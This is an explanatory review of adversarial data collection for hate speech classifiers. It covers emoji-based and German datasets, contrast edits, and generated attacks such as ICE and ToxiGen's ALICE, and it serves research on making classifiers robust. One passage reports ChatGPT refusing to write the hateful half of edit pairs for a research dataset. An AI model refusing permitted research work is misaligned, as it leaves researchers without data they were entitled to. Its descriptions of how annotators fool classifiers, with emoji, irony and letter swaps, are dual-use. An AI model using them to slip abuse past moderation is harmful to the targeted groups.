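Two later projects adapted Vidgen and colleagues' four-round method, one to abuse that depends on emoji and the other to German. In both, a few thousand new examples made the classifier much more accurate on the kind of text the annotators had targeted. But the emoji classifier stopped improving after the first round, and about two-thirds of the German examples were translations or newspaper sentences that annotators checked but did not write.

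### Why classifiers miss hate written with emoji

Language models process emoji as characters, not pictures, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tackling online hate speech one emoji at a time*. A model therefore has to learn what each emoji means from the text around it, but hate speech datasets contain few emoji. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) found in *Hatemoji* that only 7.4% of the hateful posts in the Davidson tweets, about 100 tweets, contain emoji. BERT also replaces emoji with its "unknown" token by default, so a heart and a knife become the same input.

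To measure the problem, the researchers built HatemojiCheck, a test suite modelled on HateCheck. For two weeks they searched Twitter for suspicious combinations of emoji and words, then sorted a sample of 3,295 tweets by how the emoji conveyed hate. From this they wrote 88 sentence templates with gaps for an emoji and for one of six groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people and Muslims. Filling the gaps produced 2,126 hateful sentences.

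| What the emoji does | Hateful sentences |
|---|---|
| Replaces a threatening verb, as in "I want to [weapon] all women" | 300 |
| Replaces the name of the group | 120 |
| Replaces an insulting description, such as "vermin" | 260 |
| Replaces the group and also the verb or description | 288 |
| Adds disgust or anger to a neutral sentence, such as "My new manager is a woman" | 288 |
| Adds a cheerful face or gesture to a plainly hateful sentence | 440 |
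| Replaces letters inside a slur or another word | 430 |

The suite also contains 1,804 edited versions of these sentences. Some are contrast edits, which redirect the hatred at something harmless ("I hate pizza") or change it to affection. Others replace the emoji with words, usually without changing the label, to show whether a classifier's mistakes come from the emoji or from the rest of the sentence.

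The best existing classifier tested was DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on the older hate speech datasets and all four rounds of text from Vidgen and colleagues. Most of its mistakes came from the emoji. It labelled 72% of the original sentences correctly, and 93% when words replaced the emoji. It caught 33% of the hateful sentences in which an emoji stood for the group, and 3% of those in which emoji replaced two parts of the sentence. Perspective caught 14% of the first kind and none of the second.

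### Three rounds of emoji attacks

Kirk and colleagues then asked ten trained annotators to fool this DeBERTa classifier in three weekly rounds of writing and retraining. Every text had to be realistic, include at least one emoji, and be clearly hateful or clearly harmless. Two other annotators checked each label. The annotators then wrote a contrast edit of every text by changing either the emoji or a few of the words. The resulting dataset, HatemojiBuild, has 5,912 entries, split evenly between hateful and non-hateful texts and also between original texts and contrast edits.

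In the first round, over 60% of the annotators' original texts fooled the classifier. The rate fell by 24 percentage points after one retraining and by only 1 more after the second, so annotators could still fool the model more than a third of the time. (These rates leave out contrast edits, which Vidgen and colleagues seem to have counted in theirs.)

At first, the annotators often used emoji in place of a group's name or the letters of a slur. Once the classifier detected these substitutions, they turned to irony and mockery. Animosity, the category for implied abuse, rose from 7% of hateful entries in the first round to 28% in the third.

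Harder entries could hide an improvement in the model, but accuracy on fixed test sets levelled off in the same way.

| Test set | Perspective | DeBERTa before emoji training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' emoji entries (593) | 50.8% | 58.5% | 75.7% | 75.9% | 74.4% |
| HatemojiCheck (3,930) | 68.9% | 77.9% | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% |
| Text entries from the four earlier rounds (4,119) | 67.9% | 82.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 82.7% |
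| HateCheck (3,728) | 76.5% | 95.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% | 96.6% |

The researchers trained each model only once, so the small differences among the last three columns may be due to chance. The jump after the first round is too large to be explained that way, and performance on text without emoji barely fell. After all three rounds, accuracy on HatemojiCheck had risen from 77% to 90% for hateful sentences and from 80% to 82% for harmless ones, so the classifier didn't improve just by flagging more sentences.

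When the researchers removed the emoji from sentences like "My new manager is a woman", the classifier still labelled most of these harmless sentences as hateful. It got only 45% of them right after the first round and 43% after the second. The suite contains only 60 such sentences, but people often write sentences like these.

Kirk and colleagues had no control group of annotators who wrote emoji posts without trying to fool a model. The original classifier's training data contained so few emoji that adding any 1,600 labelled emoji posts might have improved it a good deal. A large gain from the first batch and almost none from the next two would fit that explanation.

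The classifier did very well on the worded sentences, but the researchers had chosen those words by hand to fit the meaning. Translating emoji into words automatically before classification may be simpler but less accurate. BERTweet, a model pretrained on 850 million tweets, replaces each emoji with its official description, such as "crying face". Trained on the same data, it did significantly worse than DeBERTa in every round, although the two models differ in other ways too.

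### Helping German annotators find examples

Writing texts that fool a classifier is slow, and individual annotators run out of ideas. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, tried to solve both problems by giving annotators material to work from. Their German Adversarial Hate Speech Dataset (GAHD) has 10,996 examples, 42% of them hateful.

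The target model was gelectra-large, a German language model with about 335 million parameters, fine-tuned on about 5,200 existing tweets and newspaper comments. Seven annotators, all students or university staff, worked 30 hours each, and two more joined for the last round. The annotators received different support in each round.

1. Annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool the classifier, without help.
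2. Google Translate turned the English entries of Vidgen and colleagues into German, and the classifier labelled them. Annotators checked the translations on which its answer differed from the English label. They could also write new examples inspired by what they read.
3. The classifier labelled one million sentences from German newspapers and flagged 8,056 as hateful. Newspapers rarely print hate speech, so nearly all of these were likely to be false alarms. Annotators checked them, starting with the ones about which the classifier was most confident.
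4. Each annotator received about 300 earlier examples that the classifier had got wrong or was unsure about, and wrote contrast edits of them.

For the German version, the researchers told annotators to consider which groups and stereotypes matter in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. After the first round, the researchers had to specify that migrants from countries such as the United States and France did not count as a protected group. Translation also lost some meanings. One entry in the dataset asks the reader to imagine a world without *Deiche*, or sea walls. The English original was presumably about "dykes", which is also a slur for lesbians, but the German word doesn't have that second meaning.

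### Which kind of support worked best?

To compare the rounds fairly, Goldzycher and colleagues took 800 training examples from each one, added them to the original training data and retrained the classifier. They did the same with 800 examples drawn from all four rounds. Accuracy on the German version of HateCheck started at 76.8%, and the last column of the table shows how each addition changed it.

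| Source of examples | Examples in GAHD | Hateful | Share that fooled the classifier | Change in HateCheck accuracy from 800 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, free writing | 2,175 | 46% | 41.3% | +2.8 points |
| Round 2, translations | 4,134 | 74% | nearly 100%; 34.5% of new texts | +1.2 |
| Round 3, newspaper sentences | 3,227 | 1.5% | nearly 100% | −2.1 |
| Round 4, contrast edits | 1,460 | 39% | 37.8%; 31.3% of new texts | +1.3 |
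| All four rounds mixed | 10,996 | 42% | about 79% | +9.8 |

The translations and newspaper sentences have a rate near 100% because the researchers selected ones that had fooled the classifier. Selecting text this way is still an efficient way to collect such examples. Annotators produced about 900 successful attacks by writing freely in round 1, and found more than 7,000 by checking ready-made text in rounds 2 and 3.

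But training on 800 of these checked examples from round 2 or 3 raised macro F1 less than training on 800 handwritten ones from round 1 or 4. *Building a Benchmark Dataset for Robust German Hate Speech Detection* (Schneider and Goldzycher, 2024) argues that checked examples can still be more efficient because they are quicker to make. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many hours each round took, so readers can't calculate the gain per hour.

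Training on a single kind of example often fixed one type of mistake and caused another. Newspaper sentences, almost all of them harmless, raised accuracy on neutral statements about protected groups from 36% to 81% but reduced the share of implied insults the classifier caught from 75% to 44%. The translations, which were mostly hateful, lowered accuracy on neutral statements to 4% and raised the share of implied insults caught to 98%. Mixing the rounds improved on the original classifier in both respects, with 91% accuracy on neutral statements and 78% of implied insults caught.

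Mixing helps partly because it gives a better balance between hateful and harmless examples. Balance can't explain all of the advantage, because the round 1 examples had a similar balance to the mixture but raised accuracy by only 2.8 points. The variety of the examples seems to have helped too.

### How much did the German classifier improve?

Training on all of GAHD raised macro F1 on the GAHD test set from 62.3% to 82.2%. Macro F1 on German HateCheck rose by a similar amount, but accuracy rose by only 12.2 points, to 89.0%. Macro F1 rose more because most of the improvement was on harmless sentences, which make up 30% of HateCheck but count for half of macro F1.

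Before training on GAHD, the classifier often flagged text that merely mentioned a protected group. Training raised its accuracy from 36% to 94% on neutral statements about such groups, and from 29% to 70% on sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. It also caught more hateful sentences disguised by spaces between letters (70%, up from 48%), but fewer disguised by swapping neighbouring letters (82%, down from 96%).

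Gelectra's starting score on the GAHD test set is low partly because of how the researchers chose the examples, most of which had fooled some version of this classifier. But the examples are also difficult for systems that were never targets. On the same test set, Perspective had a macro F1 of 61.0% and OpenAI's moderation service had 69.5%.

German HateCheck is a more independent test, though not fully independent. More than a third of GAHD comes from the English entries of Vidgen and colleagues, some of which target the same weaknesses as HateCheck. Paul Röttger worked on both GAHD and HateCheck.

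It is also unclear how much of the gain came from fooling the classifier. GAHD added 7,701 training examples to about 5,200, more than doubling the training data, and an equal number of ordinary German posts might have helped too. As in the emoji project, no control group wrote examples without trying to fool a model.

### How do the two projects compare?

The table compares the two projects by their gains on HatemojiCheck and German HateCheck. "Per thousand" means per thousand unique training entries, even where the researchers used several copies of each.

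| | Emoji (HatemojiBuild) | German (GAHD) |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 5,912 | 10,996 |
| Annotators | 10 | 7, then 9 |
| Written or edited by the annotators | all | about 34% |
| Share that fooled the model, handwritten texts | over 60%, then over a third | 31% to 41% |
| Training entries | 4,728 | 7,701 |
| Accuracy before and after | 77.9% → 87.1% | 76.8% → 89.0% |
| Gain per thousand entries | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |
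| Gain from a smaller batch | 10.0 points from 1,595 entries | 9.8 points from 800 mixed entries |

The similar gains per thousand entries don't show that the two methods are equally good. The emoji project started with a well-trained classifier that had one specific gap. The German classifier had little training data and made many basic mistakes, which are usually easier to correct. The projects also used different test suites and base models. HatemojiCheck concentrates on emoji, while HateCheck covers many kinds of hate speech, and gelectra-large has about two and a half times as many parameters as the DeBERTa model.

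The last row is more informative because it compares each project with itself. The first round of emoji entries produced all of the final gain on HatemojiCheck, and 800 mixed German examples produced four-fifths of the gain from the full dataset. A team with a small budget would probably do better collecting about a thousand varied examples than continuing to add examples of one kind.

Neither project tested its final classifier against new attacks. In the emoji project, annotators attacked the models from the first two retrainings but not the third. The German annotators stopped after supplying the data for the last retraining. The final scores therefore come from fixed test sets and don't show how often people could still fool either classifier.

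### Other languages

GAHD still seems to be the best-documented dataset of this kind outside English. *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which also covers Bengali and Hindi, used it as its German dataset. In the same year, Di Bonaventura and colleagues called Vidgen and colleagues' English dataset the only dynamic hate speech benchmark, overlooking GAHD and HatemojiBuild. Recent work covers disguised abuse in other languages, such as Korean in *PHISH in MESH* (2025), but that paper used a program to alter the posts.

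The evidence beyond English therefore comes mainly from German, which is a favourable case. German has strong pretrained models and many digitised newspapers, and it is similar enough to English for thousands of translated examples to be usable. A project in a language without these advantages would have to rely more on free writing, the slowest way to find texts that fool a classifier.

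## What do small edits that reverse the label teach a classifier?

About 15,000 entries in Vidgen and colleagues' dataset are contrast edits, which change a text just enough to reverse its label. Other researchers have used these edits, and a smaller set for sexism, to test how training on such edits affects a classifier. The edits usually help on posts from sources the classifier has never seen, but they lower its accuracy on posts like its original training data and often make it flag more harmless posts that mention a group by name.

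### Why a near-identical harmless text helps

A classifier learns any pattern that separates hateful from harmless posts in its training data, even one unrelated to hate. Suppose 50 training posts contain the word "immigrants" and 40 of them are hateful. The word alone is then a useful cue, and a classifier that relies on it may flag a harmless post such as "Immigrants opened a bakery here".

An annotator can weaken a classifier's association between the word "immigrants" and hate speech by changing "Immigrants are useless" to "Immigrants are helpful" and labelling the new text harmless. Both texts contain "immigrants", so that word can't explain the difference in labels. The annotator could also write "Old laptops are useless", which is also harmless but no longer names the group.

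The table shows how the counts change if annotators edit all 50 posts and use only one of these methods for the hateful ones. The ten harmless posts become hateful and keep the name either way.

| Posts containing "immigrants" | Hateful | Harmless | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts only | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Originals plus edits that keep the name | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Originals plus edits that replace the name in hateful posts | 50 | 10 | 83% |

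If every edit leaves a word unchanged, that word ends up equally common in both classes, however uneven its original counts were. Replacing the name doesn't remove the cue and here makes it slightly stronger, but it does teach the classifier that "useless" isn't hateful in itself.

### Film reviews and contrast sets

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, developed this method and gave it the name most later papers use. They paid crowd workers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, without unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews was 79.3% accurate on other original reviews but only 55.7% accurate on edited ones. Training on both kinds raised these figures to 81.7% and 92.0%. A film's genre helped to predict the label in the original reviews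 but not in the combined set. However, the combined set was twice as large, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed similar edits for testing. They recommended that the people who built a dataset edit some of its test examples by hand, without looking at a model's answers. A model passes only if it gets every version of an example right. On ten datasets, none of them about hate speech, models did up to 25% worse on the edited examples than on the originals. The researchers kept such edits out of the training data because a model might learn new simple rules from them.

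### Removing the sexism from a tweet

In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) applied the method to sexism. They used tweets from earlier datasets, new tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but", and statements from psychological questionnaires. Five crowd workers labelled each text using a detailed definition of sexism. Other datasets had been labelled much more loosely, so the workers judged only 278 of 678 tweets from a "hostile sexism" collection to be sexist.

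Crowd workers then edited the sexist texts as little as possible to make them non-sexist while keeping them coherent. For example, a worker could make "women are usually not as smart as men" harmless by deleting "not" or by changing "smart" to "tall". The workers wrote about 2,250 edits of 1,303 texts, for 20 cents each. In further checks, the researchers found that 2.3% of the edits were still sexist and discarded them. Nobody edited harmless texts to make them sexist.

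The researchers replaced half of the non-sexist training texts with the edits, which kept the size and balance of the data the same. They tested each classifier on the original texts and on a version with all the non-sexist texts replaced by edits. A logistic regression classifier trained on original tweets from the earlier datasets had an F1 of around 90% on similar tweets, but below 70% when the non-sexist ones were edits. Across the classifiers, training with edits maintained or improved performance on the edited test sets. It also slightly raised scores on the original texts, but within the margin of error.

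A classifier could do well on this test by recognising the crowd workers' style of editing, because every edit in both the training and test data is non-sexist. The questionnaire statements give a better idea of the gain. BERT trained on all the sources together scored 60% on these statements without edits in the training data and 63% with edits.

The logistic regression classifier's word weights also suggest that it learned something about the editing. Before training with edits, "Kat", the name of a television host whom many people had insulted in ways that weren't sexist, was one of the five strongest signs that a tweet was not sexist. After training with edits, "Kat" dropped out of the top five, and "people", "kid" and "person" became the three strongest signs. Samory and colleagues interpret this as a shift to more general features. But workers who replace "women" with "people" would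 produce the same pattern, and the weights of "girl" and "man" as signs of sexism went up.

### Gains on posts from other sources

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) ran a better-controlled test in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* They used Samory and colleagues' edits for sexism and Vidgen and colleagues' edits for hate speech. Edits made up a quarter of the sexism training data and half of the hate speech training data, and the total amount of training data stayed the same. None of the test sets contained edits. The table shows macro F1 on held-out texts from the training source and on tweets from a different dataset.

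| Task and classifier | Training source, no edits | Training source, with edits | Other source, no edits | Other source, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

In every row, the edited examples lowered the score on the training source and raised it on the other source. Because they replaced ordinary examples, the gain can't come from extra data. For hate speech with BERT, however, the gain was only 3 points, and a macro F1 of 0.66 is still poor.

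The score of 0.98 is surprisingly high for text that annotators wrote to fool a classifier. Vidgen and colleagues' retrained models scored about 76 out of 100 on test sets that included contrast edits and entries by annotators whose work was not in the training data. The original entries may contain easy cues that the edits remove, or the training and test sets may contain very similar sentences.

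The edits gave no clear protection against attacks that preserve the label. When a program replaced words with synonyms, BERT's score for sexism fell by 6 points if it was trained without the edits and 4 points if trained with them. For hate speech, it fell by 2 points without the edits and 8 points with them. Sen and colleagues conclude that the edits neither help nor hurt under attack, but in their hate speech results the drop was larger with the edits. This may be because the edits teach a classifier that changing a single word can reverse the label, while a synonym attack changes words without changing the correct label.

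### Which kinds of edit help?

Sen and colleagues sorted the edits by which words annotators changed. They call an edit "construct-driven" if it changes the words most closely tied to the kind of abuse, such as gendered words for sexism and group names for hate speech. One such edit changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport", and another replaced "immigrants" with "my brother". The remaining edits reverse the label in other ways, such as adding "not" or replacing an insult with praise.

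Annotators changed gendered words in 79% of the sexism edits. Their hate speech edits were more varied. Of these, 55% changed emotional words, 23% changed words for a group and 16% changed a negation, though an edit can count in more than one category. The researchers sorted the edits with word lists, which were right for 89 of 100 pairs in a manual check.

They then trained BERT on sets in which 10% to 20% of the texts were edits, either all of one type or an equal mixture of types. Changing gendered words gave the best results for sexism on tweets from the other source, while the mixture was best for hate speech.

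### More false alarms about groups

F1 can improve even when false alarms increase. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) checked for this by testing the classifiers on HateCheck and on tweets that contain gendered words or the names of groups. The table shows the results for BERT.

| Test texts | Harmless texts flagged, no edits | Harmless texts flagged, with edits | Abusive texts missed, no edits | Abusive texts missed, with edits |
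|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with gendered words (sexism) | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| HateCheck texts about women (sexism) | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Tweets that name a group (hate speech) | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| HateCheck (hate speech) | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

In the first three rows, the classifier trained with edits caught more abuse but also flagged more harmless texts, which is a bad trade when abuse is rare. If 80 of 1,000 tweets with gendered words were sexist, training with edits would, at the first row's rates, catch about 25 more sexist tweets and wrongly flag about 190 more harmless ones, including some from women describing the sexism they face.

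A developer could get a similar tradeoff without any edits by lowering the classifier's threshold. The edits did more than that overall, because macro F1 rose in all four tests, but comparing the classifiers at the same false positive rate would be a clearer test.

HateCheck is the exception for hate speech, where training on the edits led to fewer mistakes of both kinds. Sen and colleagues found that the edits helped BERT with sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". That makes sense, since more than half of the hate speech edits changed emotional words, and many of those probably kept the group's name. Ordinary tweets mention groups in many other harmless ways, and the edits covered fewer of these.

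On HateCheck, construct-driven edits caused the most false alarms for both sexism and hate speech. We would expect this from the invented counts, because replacing "women" or "immigrants" in abusive texts produces harmless examples without those words. An equal mixture of edit types reduced the false alarms for hate speech without lowering F1.

### Do the edits teach a new shortcut?

Joshi and He (2021) argue in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that contrast edits can make a classifier ignore useful evidence. In their experiments, classifiers decide whether one sentence follows from another and answer yes-or-no questions. In one example, the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, and an annotator makes the second sentence false by changing "the two children are eating something" to "the two children are drinking something".

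The pair shows that the verb matters. But the number looks irrelevant because "two" appears in both versions, even though "three children" would also have made the sentence false. Editing pairs this way therefore removes any real evidence that annotators happen not to edit, along with misleading cues such as "immigrants".

Joshi and He prove a version of this for a simple linear model. They divide its inputs into robust features, whose relation to the label always holds, and spurious ones, whose relation to the label may disappear in new data. Each class has its own average for every feature, and annotators edit only some of the robust features. Under the paper's assumptions about scale, the edits make the model worse than no edits at all if

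$$\lVert \mu_{r1} \rVert^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767$$

where μ*ᵣ*₁ is the average of the edited features and the same quantity for all the robust features together is 1. Loosely, the edits have to cover about three-quarters of the real evidence before they do any good. The exact figure applies only to this model, but it shows that a partial set of edits can do harm.

Their experiments with RoBERTa showed the same problem. Each training set had 1,400 sentence pairs, either all ordinary or a mixture of originals and one type of edit. Training on edits that only inserted words gave 79.3% accuracy on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for ordinary data. The same training gave 55.0% accuracy on edits that changed a negation, while ordinary data gave 69.3%. Using more types of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset, even with the same number of examples.

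The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. Crowd workers often make a sentence false by adding "not", so models learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction, and the edited data contained even more of these sentences. Training with edits lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7% on sentences that contained a negation but did not contradict the first sentence.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that, for the same sentence task, training on contrast edits worked no better than training on a similar number of ordinary examples. If an edit takes as long to write as a new example, there is little reason to pay for edits as training data.

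The evidence on abuse is more favourable on this point. Sen and colleagues' 2021 experiments also compared equal amounts of data, and training with the edits gave better results on new sources for both sexism and hate speech. Joshi and He found that RoBERTa, which has more pretraining than BERT, did better on a new source when trained without edits, but for hate speech the edits still helped RoBERTa in the later study described below.

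However, the concern about shortcuts also applies to abuse detection. The main shortcut there seems to be the group's name rather than negation, and it leads classifiers to flag harmless posts. Annotators could counter this by keeping the name in many of their edits and varying how they reverse the label. They should also edit in both directions, which Samory and colleagues' workers did not do. These precautions follow from how the method works, but only varying the type of edit has been tested directly on hate speech.

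### Can language models write the edits?

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with edits by three language models: Polyjuice (which uses a version of GPT-2), Flan-T5 and ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5). They trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data and tested it on HateCheck and several datasets from other sources.

Human edits gave the best average results for hate speech, while a mixture of human and machine edits was best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came fairly close to the human ones, but edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did much worse.

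The main problem was that many machine edits failed to reverse the label. Flan-T5, for instance, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still a stereotype. Two of the researchers checked 100 edits from each model for each task and found that ChatGPT failed to reverse the label in 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits. The overall figures imply that the other two models combined failed in about 79% of sexism edits and 84% of hate speech edits.

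The researchers assumed that every machine edit reversed the label, since part of the appeal of machine edits was avoiding manual checks. Half of the hate speech training data consisted of edits, so when ChatGPT made them, about a fifth of all the training labels were probably wrong. The classifier's performance is impressive given that many errors. Checking the labels might close some of the gap between machine and human edits, but the study didn't test this.

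ChatGPT often refused to turn harmless text into hate speech, and the filter for removing these refusals missed some. As a result, the training data included messages about the importance of respect and kindness that were labelled as hate speech.

When editing hate speech, people changed an average of 6.7 tokens, compared with 14.5 for ChatGPT, 2.6 for Flan-T5 and 1.7 for Polyjuice. Very small changes often left the abuse intact. ChatGPT was more likely than people to remove words that name a group, which could make a classifier wrongly flag more harmless posts that contain those words.

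Larger changes can also be useful. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), a language model rewrote film reviews more freely, and in some settings its rewrites were better training data than human edits. Classifying reviews is easier than classifying hate speech, though, because a review usually states its opinion openly.

More recent work still uses machine edits. *SALAD* (2025) gives a language model a simple prompt that identifies the words likely to determine the label. *Labels or Input?* (2025) turns hateful memes into harmless ones and reports better F1 after training on them. Human reviewers rated most of the new memes highly but found faults in a few. Neither result shows whether current models write better text edits than people. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Newer models may reverse the label more reliably, but they may also refuse more often to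 write the hateful half of a pair.

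## Can generated attacks replace human attackers?

Annotators write attacks that no list of word swaps would produce, but the work is slow, expensive and often upsetting. A language model can write thousands of texts in an hour, so several groups have used one to add to a set of human-written attacks or to replace human attackers entirely. Training on generated texts usually makes a classifier much better at recognising similar texts, but the gains on human-written text are smaller and less certain. Many of the generated texts also have the wrong label.

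### Imitating attacks that people wrote

In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on human attacks from round 2 of Vidgen and colleagues' dataset and had it write more of them. They then tested whether training a BERT-Large classifier on the extra texts helped it handle the human attacks in rounds 3 and 4. The generator was T5, which takes one text as input and writes another. T5 is about as good as BERT-Large at recognising hate speech, so the researchers could be fairly sure that any improvement came from the new texts and not from a stronger model's knowledge.

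In their simpler method, direct imitation, the researchers cut each human attack in half and fine-tune T5 to write the second half from the first half and the label. In an invented example, T5 would receive "When those people move in" and the label "hateful", and learn to continue with "the whole street goes downhill". After training, it can write many other endings to the same beginning.

Including the label makes T5 more likely to write an ending that fits it, but nothing checks whether it does. Also, if the first half already contains a slur, hardly any ending will make the whole text harmless.

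### Steering each word towards the label

The second method, called imitation and controlled exploration (ICE), adds a small classifier that guides T5 while it writes.

1. Fine-tune T5 on the human attacks for two tasks: completing a text from its first half, and predicting a text's label.
2. Freeze T5 and train a classifier with a single layer to predict the label from T5's internal activations.
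3. Save a copy of T5, freeze the small classifier, and give T5 the first half of a human attack.
4. Before T5 writes each token, adjust its parameters in ten small steps to lower the loss given below.
5. Let the adjusted T5 write the next token, then repeat step 4 until the text is complete.
6. Restore the saved copy of T5 and move on to the next human attack.

The loss in step 4 is

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{copy}}$$

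where *L*label is high when the small classifier doubts that the text so far has the intended label, and *L*copy is high when the text departs from the human attacker's own ending. The number λ sets the balance between them. With a high λ, T5 tends to repeat the human attack, while a lower one leaves it freer to write something new.

A single-layer classifier would normally be a poor guide here, since these texts fooled much larger models. To get around this, Sinha and colleagues train it on the correct labels for the same attacks they later use as starting points. But T5 is trained on those attacks too and often repeats whole phrases, so most of ICE's output recombines existing text. In an example from another task, it combined a sentence about the growing population of Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain Resort to get "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

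### Did the imitations help against later attacks?

The baseline classifier trained on the human entries from rounds 1 and 2. Each of the other classifiers also trained on texts generated from round 2. The table shows the AUC on test entries from each round, averaged over three training runs, with the standard error.

| Extra training texts | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 ± 0.001 | 0.78 ± 0.003 | 0.77 ± 0.001 |
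| TextFooler word swaps | 0.78 ± 0.011 | 0.77 ± 0.012 | 0.76 ± 0.009 |
| BERT-Attack word swaps | 0.78 ± 0.013 | 0.76 ± 0.015 | 0.77 ± 0.017 |
| Direct imitation | 0.84 ± 0.013 | 0.77 ± 0.034 | 0.76 ± 0.018 |
| ICE | 0.83 ± 0.032 | 0.80 ± 0.024 | 0.79 ± 0.018 |

Both kinds of imitation clearly helped on round 2, the round they imitated. On the later rounds, direct imitation didn't help at all, although the paper's text reports improvements from both methods. ICE gained 0.02 on each later round, but that is about the size of its standard error and, with only three runs, could easily be luck.

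Word swaps did not help against the later human rounds either. Sinha and colleagues claim in their abstract that attacks of this kind degrade robustness, but for hate speech the drops are 0.02 or less and within the margin of error. They attribute the small gain from word swaps on round 2 to the many minimal edits in that round. This can't be the whole explanation, because half of the entries in rounds 3 and 4 are also small edits of other entries.

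Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote the entries in rounds 3 and 4 to fool particular RoBERTa models, not a classifier trained with ICE, so even a clear gain on those rounds would not have shown robustness to new attacks. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and leave new rounds of human attacks to future work.

### Results that come from a different task

The paper's larger gains, and several of its best-known findings, come from language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On this task, ICE raised accuracy on the next two human rounds from 32.5% to 43.4% and from 29.4% to 39.9%. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%, so the classifier went from chance level or slightly below to somewhat above it.

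Sinha and colleagues also used this task to test two common ways to judge an attack program: how many of its texts have the right label and how often they fool the classifier. They labelled 100 texts from each generator by hand and counted only correctly labelled texts towards the attack success rate.

| Generator | Texts with the right label | Attack success rate | Accuracy on the next human round after training |
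|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | 27.9% |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% | 39.1% |
| ICE | 78% | 88% | 43.4% |

TextFooler fooled the classifier most often but was the least useful for training. Direct imitation produced the most wrong labels but was still far more useful than TextFooler. The researchers conclude that neither attack success nor label accuracy predicts how much a generator will help. That seems right for attack success, but the evidence on labels is thinner. The comparison includes only three generators, and the one with the most correct labels also gave the best result.

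About 1,000 human attacks are enough to train the generator. With 1,024 examples, direct imitation raised accuracy on the next two rounds to 36.5% and 36.1%, though accuracy on the original round fell slightly. With 500 examples or fewer, the gains mostly disappeared. But the classifier had already trained on the full set of about 16,900 human attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that a project with only 1,000 attacks could generate the rest. Nobody repeated this test on hate speech.

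### Using a classifier's mistakes to guide GPT-3

A generator can also work without any human attacks. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) wanted statements about minority groups that classifiers misjudge, both insults without offensive words and harmless remarks that name a group. For each of 13 groups, they collected 20 to 50 harmless sentences, starting from blogs and news articles, and a similar set of subtly toxic ones, starting from hate forums and Reddit. When they gave GPT-3 a few sentences from one set, it usually generated another of the same kind.

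Most of the 274,186 statements in ToxiGen come from this prompting alone. For the remaining 14,174, a method called ALICE brought in a classifier to influence GPT-3's choice of words. The classifier was HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra pretraining on abusive text. ALICE scores each possible next token by

$$\lambda_L \log p_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_C \log p_{\text{CLF}}$$

where *p*LM is the probability that GPT-3 gives the token and *p*CLF is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong answer once the token is added. Hartvigsen and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. After a toxic prompt, the wrong answer is "benign", so ALICE looks for toxic statements that seem harmless to the classifier. After a harmless prompt, the wrong answer is "toxic".

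Suppose that GPT-3 has a toxic prompt and has written "Immigrants are". It gives "useless" a probability of 0.30 and "everywhere" a probability of 0.10. The classifier's benign score would be 0.20 with the first word and 0.90 with the second. The scores, using natural logarithms, are −1.41 for "useless" and −1.20 for "everywhere", so ALICE prefers "everywhere". (These numbers are invented, and the real method keeps ten partial sentences in play at once.)

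The example also shows the danger that a generated attack may not be hateful, since "Immigrants are everywhere" might be a complaint or a plain observation. The easiest way to make a classifier call a text benign is to write a benign text, and ALICE has no separate check that the insult is still there.

### How many ToxiGen labels were right?

ToxiGen labels each statement according to its prompt, so a statement that GPT-3 wrote after toxic examples counts as toxic. To see how well this worked, Hartvigsen and colleagues generated two statements from each of 125 prompts, one with ALICE and one without, and asked crowd workers to rate how harmful they were.

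| | Without ALICE | With ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts whose statement people rated toxic | 67.7% | 40.3% |
| Harmless prompts whose statement people rated harmless | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Statements that fooled HateBERT | 16.8% | 26.4% |

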